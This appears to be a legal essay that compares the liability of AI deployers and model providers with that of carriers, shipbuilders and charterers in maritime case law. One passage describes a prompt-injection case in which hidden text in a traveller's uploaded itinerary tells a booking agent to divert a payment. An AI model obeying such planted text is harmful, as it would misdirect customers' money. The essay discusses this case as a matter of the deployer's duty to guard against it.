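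The Lords addressed the fear of endless liability by limiting the period for which a carrier is responsible. They kept the rule from *W Angliss*, the 1927 case in which Mr Justice Wright held that a carrier is not liable for concealed bad work by a shipbuilder's employees. Lord Radcliffe explained that the builders are not acting for the carrier, because they do this work before the ship enters the carrier's orbit. Once it does, the carrier must inspect the ship with care and skill and correct any defect it can reasonably discover.

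According to the CML CMI Database's summary, Wright also said that a careful carrier having a ship built chooses a reputable builder. It also takes precautions such as employing skilled inspectors or requiring approval from a classification society, a body that surveys and certifies ships. A carrier might be liable if it knowingly chose a risky design, for example by leaving out a *cofferdam*, an empty space between two compartments, to make room for more cargo.

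A carrier cannot claim that a defect was hidden if it skipped the test that would have revealed it. Cargo was damaged while being loaded onto the *Happy Ranger*, and a crane hook turned out to be brittle. According to the case note *Riverstone Meat Co Pty Ltd v Lancashire Shipping Co ("The Muncaster Castle")*, nobody had tested the hook as required. The carrier had breached its duty.

Cargo can also fall outside the carrier's responsibility. On 4 July 1993 a container exploded on the deck of the *Kapitan Sakharov* in the Gulf. The fire spread to a hold containing eight tanks of isopentane, a liquid more flammable than petrol, and the ship sank early the next day. Two seamen died. In *Northern Shipping Company v Deutsche Seereederei Gmbh & Ors* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the container had held a dangerous chemical that its shipper had not declared. The chemical made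 the ship unseaworthy, but the carrier had no reason to suspect it, and the people who packed the container were not doing any part of the carrier's job. The carrier was at fault for the isopentane, however, because it had stowed the tanks in a badly ventilated hold, contrary to international safety rules.

The courts held that the company that shipped the chemical had to pay the carrier for the damage from the first explosion and the fire on deck. The carrier could not recover the loss of the ship, because its own bad stowage was also an effective cause of the sinking. The carrier also had to compensate the company that shipped the isopentane for what the fire in the hold destroyed.

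### Preparing an AI agent

No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent, so how they would apply has to be inferred. The deployer is the nearest counterpart to the carrier, because it makes the promise to the customer and prepares the agent for the work. That preparation includes testing the agent, writing its standing instructions, deciding which tools it may use and setting up monitoring. An agent would be unfit if it had a defect that a prudent deployer who knew of it would have corrected before letting the agent work for customers.

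Suppose an airline notifies the travel company that its booking system lists overnight flights under the date of arrival. An employee files the notice but does not add it to the rebooking agent's instructions, and the agent books a passenger onto a flight on the wrong day. Under the reasoning in the *Libra*, the company could not defend itself by showing that the model was capable and the notice was on file, since the ship also had a competent master and the warning on board. The company would be liable even under a rule that excused an agent's errors during a task.

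If the company had paid a consultancy to write the instructions and set the permissions, the *Muncaster Castle* rule would make the company liable for the consultancy's mistakes, even those it could not have spotted. This is hard on a small company that hired experts because it lacked their knowledge. But the company chose the consultancy and can bargain for an indemnity, whereas its customers may not know that the consultancy exists.

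A party with an indemnity may recover only part of its loss. Carey concludes that if an outside firm navigates an autonomous ship from shore, the carrier would still be responsible for due diligence in making the ship and the control centre seaworthy. The carrier could try to recover from the firm, but a standard contract for such services generally caps the firm's liability at ten times its annual fee.

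Under paragraph 142, an operator with good tools and a reasonable workload who overlooks one alert while monitoring agents has made an error during the task. If the operator missed the alert because the company had one person watching fifty agents, the fault lies in the company's system and the company would be liable.

The *Happy Aras* suggests that a deployer would need more evidence than a model's published test scores. Like the master's certificates, those scores are some evidence of general ability but weak evidence of how an agent will handle one company's bookings with that company's tools. A careful deployer would also keep records of its own tests, the faults it found and what it changed.

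A customer can introduce a danger, as the shipper did on the *Kapitan Sakharov*. For example, a traveller might upload, perhaps unknowingly, an itinerary with hidden text that instructs the agent to send a payment elsewhere. The carrier had no reason to suspect the container, but hidden-text attacks are well known, so a careful deployer would screen documents and limit payments. If the deployer had let its agent pay any account without approval, the missing limit would be like the isopentane in the hold, and the deployer would probably have to bear the loss even if it could identify whoever planted the text.

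### The model provider as shipbuilder

A model provider resembles a shipbuilder more than a repairer, because it usually trains its model before a deployer chooses it, and for many deployers at once. Under the *Angliss* rule, a deployer would not be liable to its customers for a hidden flaw from training if it had chosen a reputable provider, read what the provider had published about the model's weaknesses and tested the model carefully. It might be liable if it had knowingly accepted a risk, for example by using a cheaper model that often confused dates.

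The *Angliss* rule protects the carrier without making the shipbuilder liable. A cargo owner whose goods are ruined by a builder's hidden fault must recover from the builder or bear the loss. A traveller stranded by a model's hidden fault would be in the same position with the model provider, usually without a contract to sue on. Excusing the deployer would therefore be fair to customers only if they had a workable claim against the provider.

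Adapting a model makes it harder to distinguish building from repair. If the travel company hires a specialist to train the model further on the company's past bookings, the work resembles a repair, and the company would be liable for the specialist's carelessness. If the provider does the same training before supplying the model, the work looks like part of building it, though the passenger's loss would be the same.

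The comparison fits *hosted models* worst, because they stay on the provider's computers and deployers use them through a paid connection. Lord Radcliffe's carrier takes over a finished ship and inspects it, but the deployer of a hosted model never takes it over. A shipbuilder's work normally ends on delivery, whereas the provider runs the model for every booking and so takes part in the service that the travel company has promised. This weakens the argument that every fault remains the provider's because the model never enters the deployer's orbit. The Court of Appeal's reasoning in the *Kapitan Sakharov* depended on whether the careless party was performing part of the carrier's function. On that test, training the model is like building a ship, but running it for the company's customers is closer to the repairer's work on the *Muncaster Castle*, for which the carrier was liable.

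The provider can also change a hosted model after deployment, so an agent that passed its tests may later fail them. Because the Hague duty ends when the ship sails, applying it to an agent that runs continuously would require deciding what counts as departure. If departure were the day of launch, the deployer would have no duty to check the agent again. It makes more sense to treat each task as a new voyage, since a carrier owes the duty afresh each time it sails with cargo. A careful deployer would then keep to one version of the model, where the provider allows this, and repeat its tests before moving to another. If the provider changes the model without notice, the deployer cannot test the new version first, which is a good reason for the provider to ultimately bear the loss.

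A surveyor can open up a ship's valves, but the deployer of a hosted model can only give it tasks and look at the results. Such tests easily miss rare faults. Even if the tests are just like real bookings, a fault that affects one booking in 1,000 has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 test bookings, yet it would spoil about ten of the next 10,000 real ones.

Sir Nigel Teare suspects that it will be similarly hard to prove that the owner of an autonomous ship was negligent in failing to notice that its navigation software was unfit, according to The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023). The Hague Rules would reduce this difficulty, because once the cargo owner has shown that an unfit ship caused the loss, the carrier has to prove that it took care. But if courts readily accepted that a flaw in a model was undiscoverable,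 deployers would seldom be liable for what their models did.

Standards of care also rise with experience. Even the appeal judges who excused the *Muncaster Castle*'s owners warned that, after this accident, leaving a repairer's fitter unsupervised might no longer count as good practice.

Deployers can also guard against flaws that they cannot find. They know that models sometimes get dates wrong, even if they cannot predict which booking will be affected. A flaw in the model need not make the agent unfit if the deployer has arranged to catch the error in time, just as an open porthole need not make a ship unfit if the crew can reach it and close it. The travel company could have its software compare each booking with the passenger's request before it pays. If it left out such an easy check, it would struggle to blame the model provider for a wrong date.

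## Bareboat and time charters, self-hosted and hosted models

A shipowner that hires out its ship on a time charter keeps running it with its own master and crew. Under a *bareboat charter* (or demise charter), the charterer takes the ship without a crew, appoints its own and acts as owner until the charter ends.

The provider of a hosted AI model runs the model on its own computers, while the provider of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights. A deployer can download the weights and run the model on its own machines, which engineers call self-hosting. Charter law may fit hosted models better than the comparison with a shipbuilder does, because courts have long had to decide whether a ship's user has taken it over from the owner.

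### Possession, command and navigation

Guzman, a longshoreman, was unloading the *Carib* in Puerto Rico when a shackle broke and one of the ship's booms fell on him. He sued the owner, Pichirilo, who replied that Bordas & Company had the ship on a bareboat charter when the defect arose. Bordas was also Guzman's employer, and the local workers' compensation law limited what he could recover from it. If the defence had succeeded, he would have had only that limited claim.

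In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Guzman v. Pichirilo* (1962), Justice Tom Clark wrote that an owner creates a bareboat charter only if it "completely and exclusively" gives up "possession, command, and navigation" of the ship. He considered such a charter close to an outright transfer of ownership. Anything less is a time charter, a charter for a single voyage, or no charter at all.

The owner has to prove the transfer, and Clark called the burden heavy because courts are reluctant to find a bareboat charter when the dealings also fit a lesser arrangement. A federal appeals court gave a practical reason for this reluctance in *Deal v. A. P. Bell Fish Co* (1982), saying that a bareboat charter often frees from liability the only party that can afford to pay. Pichirilo's sole witness was a partner in Bordas, who testified that his firm paid for the seamen, food, repairs and drydocking and gave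 the owner $200 a month. Those terms are normal in a bareboat charter, but the captain testified that he worked for the owner, and the trial judge did not believe the partner. The Supreme Court reinstated the judge's finding that Pichirilo was liable.

A promise to maintain the ship is strong evidence that the owner has kept possession. During the American Civil War, Leary chartered his steamer *Mattano* to the US government, promising to keep it in good condition and supply its crew. The ship sank on a hidden anchor while leaving a wharf on the harbour-master's orders. In *Leary v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated his promises about the ship's upkeep and cargo as conclusive evidence that he had kept possession and control. The government had agreed to cover only extraordinary risks, so Leary bore the loss.

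Courts look more at what the parties did than at what they signed. Torch, a pipe-laying company, used a small vessel, the *Chantel Lynn*, for $165 a day under a written agreement that it apparently never signed. It stored, crewed, repaired and insured the vessel, and listed it among its own assets when bidding for work. In *Torch, Inc. v. Alesich* (1998), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that this was a bareboat charter. The president of the company that owned the vessel sometimes captained it, but as Torch's employee, so the owner had not kept command.

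MacLeod sorts charters into two classes by who has possession and control of the ship. In a *bailment*, the charterer takes both. In a *carriage charter*, the owner keeps both and provides a service. A sham bareboat charter is a carriage charter presented as a bailment. Typically, a boat operator has its passengers sign a bareboat charter, which on paper makes them responsible for their own safety, but the operator picks the captain and runs the trip itself.

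### Crew, maintenance and condition at delivery

The type of charter decides who pays for the crew's mistakes. In *Forrester v. Ocean Marine Indem. Co* (1993), passengers on a crewboat jumped down to the dock without waiting for the gangplank, and a mechanic, Forrester, fell. The oil company Arco had the boat on time charter, and an Arco employee had motioned the passengers towards the back of the boat. The trial judge found Arco liable, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in an unpublished opinion. It explained that a time charterer is liable for its own negligence, but not for the crew's negligence or for an unfit ship. The employee's gesture and some general safety instructions did not take control away from the crew.

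| | Bareboat charter | Time charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the master and crew? | Charterer | Shipowner |
| Who is liable for their negligence? | Charterer | Shipowner |
| Who maintains the ship? | Charterer | Shipowner |
| Who is liable for defects present at delivery? | Shipowner, though in English law probably only for those it knew or should have known of | Shipowner |
| Who is liable for defects that arise later? | Charterer, and in some US courts the shipowner too | Shipowner |

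The owner and charterer can change these starting points between themselves by contract. The shipping association BIMCO publishes a widely used bareboat form. According to the law firm CMS, the earlier version required the owner to use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy at delivery, whereas the 2017 version makes seaworthiness at delivery an absolute duty.

A shipowner can still be exposed to claims after handing over the ship under a bareboat charter. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. The Yaka* (1963), a longshoreman was standing on a stack of pallets in the *Yaka* when a plank with a hidden defect broke. The bareboat charterer, Pan-Atlantic, had supplied the pallet. The court treated Pan-Atlantic as the owner during the charter and held it liable for the unseaworthiness. That liability also supported a claim against the ship itself, which US maritime law allows, so the actual owner,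 Waterman, could have lost its ship. The trial judge had ordered Pan-Atlantic to reimburse Waterman under an indemnity clause in the charter.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether an owner in Waterman's position was also personally liable. The Fifth Circuit held in *Baker v. Raymond International, Inc.* (1981) that it was, at least to seamen. Baker was hurt on a barge in the Persian Gulf that an American company had supplied to its Saudi affiliate. The judges thought an injured seaman should not have to guess when a defect arose or whether a bareboat charter was valid. He could sue the owner, and the owner and charterer could then settle between themselves who bore the final cost. The owner could usually limit its liability to the value of the vessel.

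Most US appeals courts disagree and let a bareboat charter protect the owner, according to *Bareboat Charters: Can a Shipowner Limit Liability to Third Parties?*, a note in the Georgia State University Law Review. English law is closer to the majority view. Baughen (2015) explains in *Lease Finance and Demise Charters* that an owner is very unlikely to be liable in negligence for how a bareboat charterer runs the ship. The possible exception is damage from a defect present at delivery that the owner knew or should have known about. If such a defect was a material cause of the loss, the owner would be liable even if the charterer's negligence contributed.

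Legislatures have sometimes overridden this division. The international convention on oil pollution from tankers makes the registered owner strictly liable up to a limit, even if the ship is on bareboat charter, and requires insurance for tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil. Victims can find an owner listed in a public register more easily than whoever was running the ship.

### Three ways to obtain a model

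The comparison with AI is an inference from these cases. The travel company in the earlier examples could build its rebooking agent on a downloaded model, build it on a hosted one, or buy a finished rebooking service from another firm. Downloading a model resembles a bareboat charter, and using a hosted model resembles a time charter. Buying the finished service resembles paying for carriage, since a cargo owner contracts for a result and has no part in running the ship. The firm selling the service is then the deployer.

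| | Downloaded open-weight model | Hosted model | Finished agent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model? | Deployer | Provider; the deployer can change its own instructions and may be able to order extra training | Seller or its model provider |
| Who can monitor it? | Deployer | Provider sees the model's traffic; deployer sees what the agent does | Seller; the buyer sees results |
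| Who can log its work? | Deployer | Both, each for its own part | Seller, which decides what to share |
| Who can stop it? | Deployer, on its own machines; nobody can stop every copy | Provider for everyone; deployer for its own agent | Seller; the buyer can cancel or withdraw access |

A download of model weights passes the test in *Guzman* fairly easily. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that once weights are public, their developer cannot update the copies, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. A deployer that runs the model itself also takes over work much like a bareboat charterer's. *Unlocking the Weights*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley for companies considering open-weight models, lists access controls, maintenance, usage monitoring and safeguards among the tasks that move to such a deployer.

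Licences often restrict commercial use, the number of users or the training of competing models, but these terms probably do not leave the provider in possession of the model. A bareboat charterer has possession of the ship even if the charter restricts where it trades, and a provider that learns of a breach cannot take the model back.

Many deployers use open-weight models that other companies host for a fee. The host is then like a bareboat charterer that crews a ship and lets it to someone else on a time charter. The deployer would look first to the host for operating failures, and the provider that trained the model would be like the shipowner, who does not operate the ship.

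The time charter is a looser fit for hosted models. The provider keeps the weights, maintains the model and decides when to update it, much as Leary kept the *Mattano* in good condition. If the comparison held throughout, the provider would bear the final cost when the model carelessly chose the wrong date, and the travel company would pay only for its own mistakes, such as a bad instruction. This would be a large change, because the deployer is much more involved in each step than a time charterer. It decides which tools the agent can use, in what order, and which actions need approval. The judges in *Forrester* relieved the charterer of liability for the crew because it did not control the details of running the boat, whereas a deployer controls many details of how the agent runs.

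A time-chartered ship also has a master who attends to it. A hosted model may serve thousands of deployers at once, and probably nobody at the provider is watching any particular booking. The provider therefore possesses the model but lacks a master's knowledge of the voyage. A fair division would make the provider liable for faults in the model and the hosting, and the deployer liable for whatever it added. Liability for the model's wrong choices during a booking would remain in dispute, because both companies influence those choices.

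If the travel company buys a finished service, it is buying a result, but its passengers' contracts are still with the travel company. Under the *Muncaster Castle* rule, it would be liable to them for the seller's careless preparation and would have to recover its loss from the seller.

Software contracts can resemble sham bareboat charters. A seller might call its agent self-hosted and give the customer "sole control" in its terms, yet update the model remotely, receive copies of the logs and be able to switch the agent off. On MacLeod's approach, the label would matter little. The seller would have kept command, and under the rule in *Guzman* it would have to prove otherwise. Putting this burden on the seller suits AI contracts, because the seller usually knows far better than the customer what control it still has over the software.

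### A ship that comes with its crew

The main objection to comparing a download with a bareboat charter is that a downloaded model is ship and crew at once. A bareboat charterer is liable for its crew's negligence because it chose the crew. It can interview a master, check his references, give him orders, and replace him while keeping the ship. The textbook *Bareboat Charters* even explains that the charterers possess the ship through the master and crew, who act under their orders.

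A deployer that downloads a model receives both the equipment and the judgement that guides it. The provider selected the training data and decided which behaviour to reward. The deployer had no part in forming that judgement and cannot remove it without giving up the model. If the rebooking agent misreads a date, the error may come from something the provider did months before the travel company had heard of the model. On this view, the arrangement would be a time charter, in which the ship comes with the owner's crew, and the provider should pay for the model's errors of judgement.

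Clark accepted in *Guzman* that an owner can hand over a vessel "complete with captain" if the captain takes the charterer's orders during the hire. Torch's captain was the president of the company that owned the vessel, and the arrangement was still a bareboat charter. The classification depends on whose orders the crew must follow, and a downloaded model follows the instructions of whoever runs it.

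The judges in *Baker* used a similar approach to decide whether one company had "borrowed" another's worker. Their nine questions included who controlled the work, who supplied the tools and workplace, whether the original employer had ended its relationship with the worker, and who could fire him. For a downloaded model, nearly every answer points to the deployer. *Baker* concerned which company an injured worker could sue as his employer, not who pays for his mistakes, but both questions depend largely on control.

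These cases answer the objection only in part. A captain on loan can change his habits when ordered to double-check dates, but a model may keep misreading them after its deployer has told it to check, because instructions do not always overcome tendencies formed in training. The right to give orders provides less control when the crew, or the model, cannot reliably carry them out.

The rule on a ship's condition at delivery deals with the rest of the objection better. If a model had a serious flaw at release, and the provider knew or should have known of it, the provider could be liable for the resulting loss, as a shipowner could be for a defect that predated delivery. But this rule could easily displace the other one, because almost any mistake by a model is partly due to weights that the provider fixed before release, whereas a sailor's lapse is not a defect in the ship. If every such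 mistake counted as a defect at delivery, the provider would in effect be insuring everyone who downloaded the model against its mistakes.

Shipping law can limit this because a few mistakes need not make a sailor incompetent, as the court accepted in *Happy Aras*. A model that misreads one date in 10,000, with no pattern, would be like a competent sailor who makes occasional mistakes, and the deployer would bear the loss. A model that misreads every date written with the day before the month would be unfit for bookings in much of the world. A careful provider should have found this fault and published a warning. If it had published one, a deployer that used the model anyway would have accepted the risk.

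The deployer also supplies some crew of its own, the operators who watch the agent, approve payments and can stop it. Unmanned ships raise the same question of who supplies the crew, because a charterer that provided the shore control centre and its staff would take over much of what a bareboat charterer does. Operators who approve each payment before the agent makes it come fairly close to being a crew, while those whose agent makes hundreds of bookings overnight are more like an owner ashore who hears about the voyage afterwards.

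### Fine-tuning and the change of crew

A deployer can try to change the crew it received by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on new data so that its weights change. If this amounted to replacing the crew, the ship-and-crew objection would no longer apply to fine-tuned models, and the deployer would be liable for their mistakes.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, raises a similar question. It gives most of the duties for a general-purpose model to its provider and far fewer to a business that only uses it, but a business that modifies a model may become a provider itself. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank changes to a model by depth. The lightest are better prompts and different settings, such as how random the output is. Connecting the model to a company's documents, so that it draws its answers from them, is the next level. Fine-tuning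 goes deeper, and the deepest change is *distillation*, in which a smaller new model learns to imitate a larger one.

Hacker and Holweg propose a two-part legal test for whether a modification is substantial, based on how much computing power went into it and whether it introduced or increased a risk. A business that made a substantial modification would become the provider of the modified model under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the revised Product Liability Directive, the EU's rules on compensation for defective products. Small firms would have simpler compliance duties but the same liability.

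In shipping terms, most of these changes fall short of replacing the crew. Prompts are like orders, and a library of company documents is like the charts on board. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by relying on outdated manuals. This resembles a ship that sails with old charts, and the fault lies with whoever supplied them. Fine-tuning is more like sending the crew on a course. Some methods train only small added modules, and even extensive fine-tuning leaves most of what the model learned before. Distillation comes closest to replacing the crew, but the new crew learned the job by copying the old one.

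The computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. A short course could teach a crew one dangerous habit, and a little fine-tuning on badly chosen examples could do the same to a model. Hacker and Holweg describe a hypothetical model that falsely accuses a professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data contained many news reports of similar accusations at the same institution. The examination of risks should catch such a case even if the fine-tuning took little computing power.

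They also suggest tracing a fault by giving the same task to the original version, if the provider has kept it. If that version behaves properly under standard conditions, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. The provider would then generally not be liable for a risk that arose solely from how others applied the model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or to warn of limitations it knew about.

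The test is useful but does not settle every case. Models can give different answers to the same question, so testers would have to repeat the task many times. The base model may also have a weakness that appears only after fine-tuning. Suppose it slightly favours American date formats, and the travel company's training on American bookings makes this much worse. The base model and the fine-tuning have then both contributed to the error. Under the English rule that Baughen describes, the owner is liable if a defect present at delivery was a material cause of the loss, even if the charterer's negligence made things worse. By the same reasoning, the deployer would be liable for what its fine-tuning changed, and the provider would still be liable for defects already in the base model.

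### Giving a model away

A bareboat owner earns hire, whereas the provider of an open-weight model may give it away. The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that giving a model away should not free its provider from liability. In his view, the assumption that open releases are immune depends on charitable immunity, a discredited theory that protected charities from claims by people they had harmed. The public benefit of a free model does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

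Choi's earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares free software to donated food and blood. At common law, liability for tainted food is the same whether or not the food was a charitable gift, though legislatures have since given donors limited protection. Choi recognises practical obstacles to liability for free software, since its contributors are often anonymous and scattered, and adds that its licence terms support a long tradition of not penalising negligent work.

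Buytaert, who supports open-weight models, assigns responsibility according to control and reaches a partly similar conclusion. In his view, a provider should be responsible for how it trains, tests and documents a model and for whether it releases it. The builder of a product should be responsible for the tools and permissions it gives the model, and users for deliberate misuse. His example is his own web software project, Drupal, which is not responsible for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with it but controls how it handles reports of security flaws.

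The two views differ over harm that appears after release. If responsibility ended when control did, a provider could escape nearly all liability by publishing the weights. That would be an extreme case of Kolt's worry that companies will reduce their exposure by controlling less. Choi's comparison with food donation avoids this problem. A donor has no control over a meal when somebody eats it, but can still be liable if the food was tainted when donated. The bareboat rule on condition at delivery works the same way. Buytaert's principle also gives this result if the decision to release counts as an exercise of control, as it should.

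The strongest reason to impose less liability on providers of open models is that they may receive nothing from a release to cover claims. The owner of the *Chantel Lynn* had $165 a day to set against the risk. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition and leave everyone else dependent on a few companies. But Choi asks for due care rather than a guarantee, so a provider that tested sensibly and published its findings would have a good defence. A cap on its liability would be harder to set than a shipowner's, which is based on the value of the vessel, because a free model has no obvious equivalent.

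When a bareboat charter ends, the owner gets its ship back and can repair it. Baughen describes a Singapore case, the *Chem Orchid*, in which the owner ended the charter but did not use its contractual right to retake the ship. The court thought it arguable that possession had passed back to the owner anyway, which exposed it to claims over cargo that the former charterer went on accepting. The provider of an open-weight model cannot retake or correct the copies that others are running, even if it discovers a serious flaw a year after release, so a duty to repair them would make little sense.

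After release, the provider can still warn users about a flaw, as Drupal's security team does when it publishes a fix and urges site owners to install it. A reasonable duty would be to publish a warning promptly, along with a corrected version if the provider has one. If the travel company ignored the warning and kept using the old weights, it would have little basis for passing later losses back to the provider.

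## Charterers' orders and the master's control of navigation

Under a time charter, the master works for the shipowner but takes some orders from the charterer. In the New York Produce Exchange form, a standard contract for dry cargo ships, clause 8 puts the master "under the orders and directions of the Charterers as regards employment and agency" and requires him to sail "with the utmost despatch". Clause 26 keeps the owner responsible for navigation. *Employment* here means the commercial use of the ship, so the charterer may choose the port, but the master decides how to steer into it.

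Some decisions seem to involve both employment and navigation, and the classification can determine who pays. According to *Rights to Routes*, an article in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, most charters on this form adopt the Hague Rules, including their exception for navigational fault. An owner whose master disobeys an employment order without a good reason has broken the contract, but if the disobedience counts as navigation, the exception protects the owner even when the master was careless.

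### A disputed route across the Pacific

In early 1994, and again that spring, charterers ordered the *Hill Harmony* to carry cargo from Vancouver to Japan. On the advice of a weather routing company, they told the master to follow the great circle, the shortest route, which runs well to the north. Both times he took a longer southern route, explaining that he had met heavy weather in the north some months before. *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, in the same journal, reports that this added about 7.7 days and 1,200 miles to the first voyage, and four days and 900 miles to the second. The charterers claimed almost $90,000 for the extra time and fuel, according to *The Hill Harmony*, a later article in that journal.

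Most of the arbitrators found for the charterers, because bad weather on an earlier voyage did not justify refusing the order. In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke reversed their decision. He thought that an order to go to a port concerned employment, but an order about how to get there concerned navigation, like telling a master which side of an island to pass. The Court of Appeal agreed with him. According to Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2000), a report by a mutual insurance club, the court reasoned that the master had acted in good faith to keep the ship safe, and that a master can make a navigational decision before leaving port.

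In December 2000 the House of Lords restored the arbitrators' decision. In the part of his speech reprinted in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001), Lord Hobhouse held that the choice of ocean route was normally a matter of employment because it concerned the ship's scheduling and earning capacity. The arbitrators had evidence that 360 ships had used the northern route within three months. Lord Hobhouse did not consider avoiding heavy weather a good reason, since ships are designed to sail safely through it. The exception did not help the owners either, because in his view the master's error had nothing to do with seamanship.

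The master may refuse a charterers' order that exposes the ship to a risk its owners have not agreed to bear, and in extreme situations he must refuse it. The UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony* adds that he can still change course for safety, decline to enter a port he considers unsafe, or leave one that becomes unsafe.

Three barristers, Lord, Box and Lawson, in *Negligence, Incompetence, Deviation and Unseaworthiness*, question the ruling. They argue that a master who changes route because he fears a storm is surely exercising seamanship, even if his fear is mistaken. They call the choice between employment and navigation a "false dichotomy" and would accept that some decisions are both, with the charterer controlling certain kinds of navigation. They also point out that a sailor might set a course of 270 degrees because his finger slipped, to avoid pirates, or to collect more cargo on the way,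 and that the legal result might differ even though the ship's track would be the same.

American arbitrators have also ruled both ways. In a 1985 case where the master again rejected the charterer's northern route, a New York panel called him "the sole judge" of the best and safest course, according to i-law's *Conduct of Officers; Supercargo; Sailing Directions; Log; Ventilation of Cargo*. A later New York panel, which the House of Lords cited, held that a master could not take a longer route against the charterer's orders.

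### Paying for the consequences of an order

A charterer that chooses a ship's voyages exposes the owner to risks the owner did not choose, so it must reimburse the owner for certain losses that result from obeying its orders. Some standard forms state this indemnity, and English courts normally imply it in the New York form. Skuld's *Indemnity Claims Arising Under Charters*, a marine insurer's guide, explains that the owner does not have to show that the charterer was at fault or that the order was unlawful.

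The charterers of the *Island Archon* sent the ship to Iraq, where local courts upheld dubious cargo claims against its owners based on unreliable certificates. In 1994 the Court of Appeal held that the charterers had to reimburse the owners. The risk was not well known when the parties signed the charter, so the owners had not agreed to bear it.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption described two limits on the indemnity. It does not cover risks that the owner has accepted in return for hire, which include the ordinary hazards of the voyage and usually the owner's own negligence. The charterer's order must also be an effective cause of the loss, though not necessarily the only one. An order that merely provides the occasion for an unrelated cause to operate is not enough.

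The charterer of the tanker *Kos* missed a payment, and the owners lawfully withdrew the ship while it was in a Brazilian port with the charterer's cargo on board. The ship lost 2.64 days before the cargo was unloaded. The majority held that the order to load was an effective cause of the delay, so the charterer owed the owners an indemnity at the market rate for that time. Lord Mance agreed that the charterer should pay, but on other legal grounds. He would have limited the indemnity to losses whose "proximate" cause was the charterer's order, and he thought the proximate cause here was the end of the charter. He cited the *White Rose*, whose charterers sent it to load in Minnesota. A worker there wandered from his post and was injured in an unfenced part of the ship, and state law made the owners liable to him. The owners could not recover from the charterers, because the order to load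 had not caused the loss in the legal sense.

Skuld also describes disputes over bad cargo, in which the owners' recovery depended largely on what a careful crew could have noticed. One ship loaded citrus pulp pellets in Brazil on its charterers' orders, and the pellets caught fire two days after it sailed. Nothing would have warned a reasonable master, so the owners recovered their losses. The master of the *Nogar Marin* signed a clean receipt for coils of iron rod that were visibly rusty. The owners had to compensate the buyers and could not pass the cost on, because the master's failure to check the coils properly was the effective cause. On a third ship, the master recorded the rust on the cargo, and the charterers issued clean bills of lading anyway. The owners settled the resulting claim for $240,000 and recovered the full amount.

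### The promise of a safe port

In many charters, the charterer also promises to send the ship only to safe ports. English courts still use the Court of Appeal's test from *The Eastern City* (1958). A port is safe if, barring some abnormal occurrence, the particular ship can reach it, use it and leave it without being exposed to "danger which cannot be avoided by good navigation and seamanship".

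The UK Supreme Court's *Gard Marine and Energy Limited v China National Chartering Company Limited* (2017) shows how much liability can depend on what counts as abnormal. On 24 October 2006 the *Ocean Victory* was at a berth in Kashima, Japan, that was exposed to long ocean swell. The only way out was a channel exposed to northerly gales. Swell and gale occurred together, and the ship ran aground while trying to leave and later broke in two. The trial judge awarded the ship's insurer about $138 million, reasoning that swell and gales were both ordinary features of the port.

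In *The Ocean Victory*, the UK Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have considered the combination of long waves and gales, which had never trapped a ship at the port before. Lord Clarke emphasised that foreseeability is not the test, since an earthquake near San Francisco is foreseeable but that alone does not make the port unsafe. The charterer's promise that a port is safe is a prediction, which courts judge as of the day the charterer gives the order. Under Lord Clarke's division of the risks, the owner bears losses from dangers that ordinary seamanship would avoid, the charterer bears losses from unavoidable dangers that are normal for that port at that time, and the owner and its insurers bear losses from abnormal events.

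In the *Athos I* case, the US Supreme Court treated the charterer's safe-berth promise as a guarantee. Viopoulos and Sarma, in *Safe-berth clauses bind to a warranty of safety*, write that the ruling brought US law into line with *The Eastern City*. Some lower courts had read such clauses as promising only due care. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement and left in place a judgment of about $73 million for the shipowner, according to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Decides Not to Rock the Boat in Frescati Shipping Co* (2020). Charterers can still promise less, and Girvin (2017) lists standard tanker charters that require only due diligence in choosing ports.

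A foreseeable loss is more likely to fall outside the indemnity, because the hire probably already covers it. Under the safe-port promise, however, the charterer bears the risk of a predictable danger at the port if good seamanship could not avoid it. An owner whose indemnity claim fails can therefore still succeed under the safe-port promise on the same facts.

### Orders and steps for an AI agent

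Courts have not yet applied this division to AI agents, so the following analogy is inferred from the shipping cases. An agent's orders are its goal, the data it receives, and the websites and systems it is sent to. Its navigation is its choice of steps, such as which search to run, how often to retry and what to do after an error.

If the travel company buys a finished rebooking agent, the seller is the deployer and the travel company's staff are the operators. The staff give the orders, as charterers do, while the seller supplies the agent's judgement. If the seller built the agent on a hosted model, a similar division applies between the seller and the model provider, because the seller's standing instructions are orders to the model. The *Hill Harmony* also had a chain of charters, and each company passed the claim for the lost days to the next. If the travel company runs a downloaded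 model itself, it both gives the orders and supplies the judgement, so the distinction does little to divide liability between companies.

The *Hill Harmony* suggests that an operator can order particular steps for commercial reasons. If its staff tell the agent to book through the airline's own system because a resale site charges more, and the agent uses the resale site without good reason, the seller should bear the extra fees. The ruling also helps separate business preferences from safety decisions. An instruction to skip the check that a passenger's name matches the passport might save time, but it is more than a choice of route.

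Data resembles cargo. If the operator gives the agent a passenger list with two people's travel dates swapped, and both dates are plausible, the fault is as hard to see as the one in the citrus pellets, and the travel company should bear the loss. If the list gives a date of 31 June, a competent agent should query it. If it doesn't, the seller would be in the position of the *Nogar Marin*'s owners. If the agent queries the date and the operator tells it to go ahead, the travel company should bear the loss, as the charterers did when they ignored the master's note about rust.

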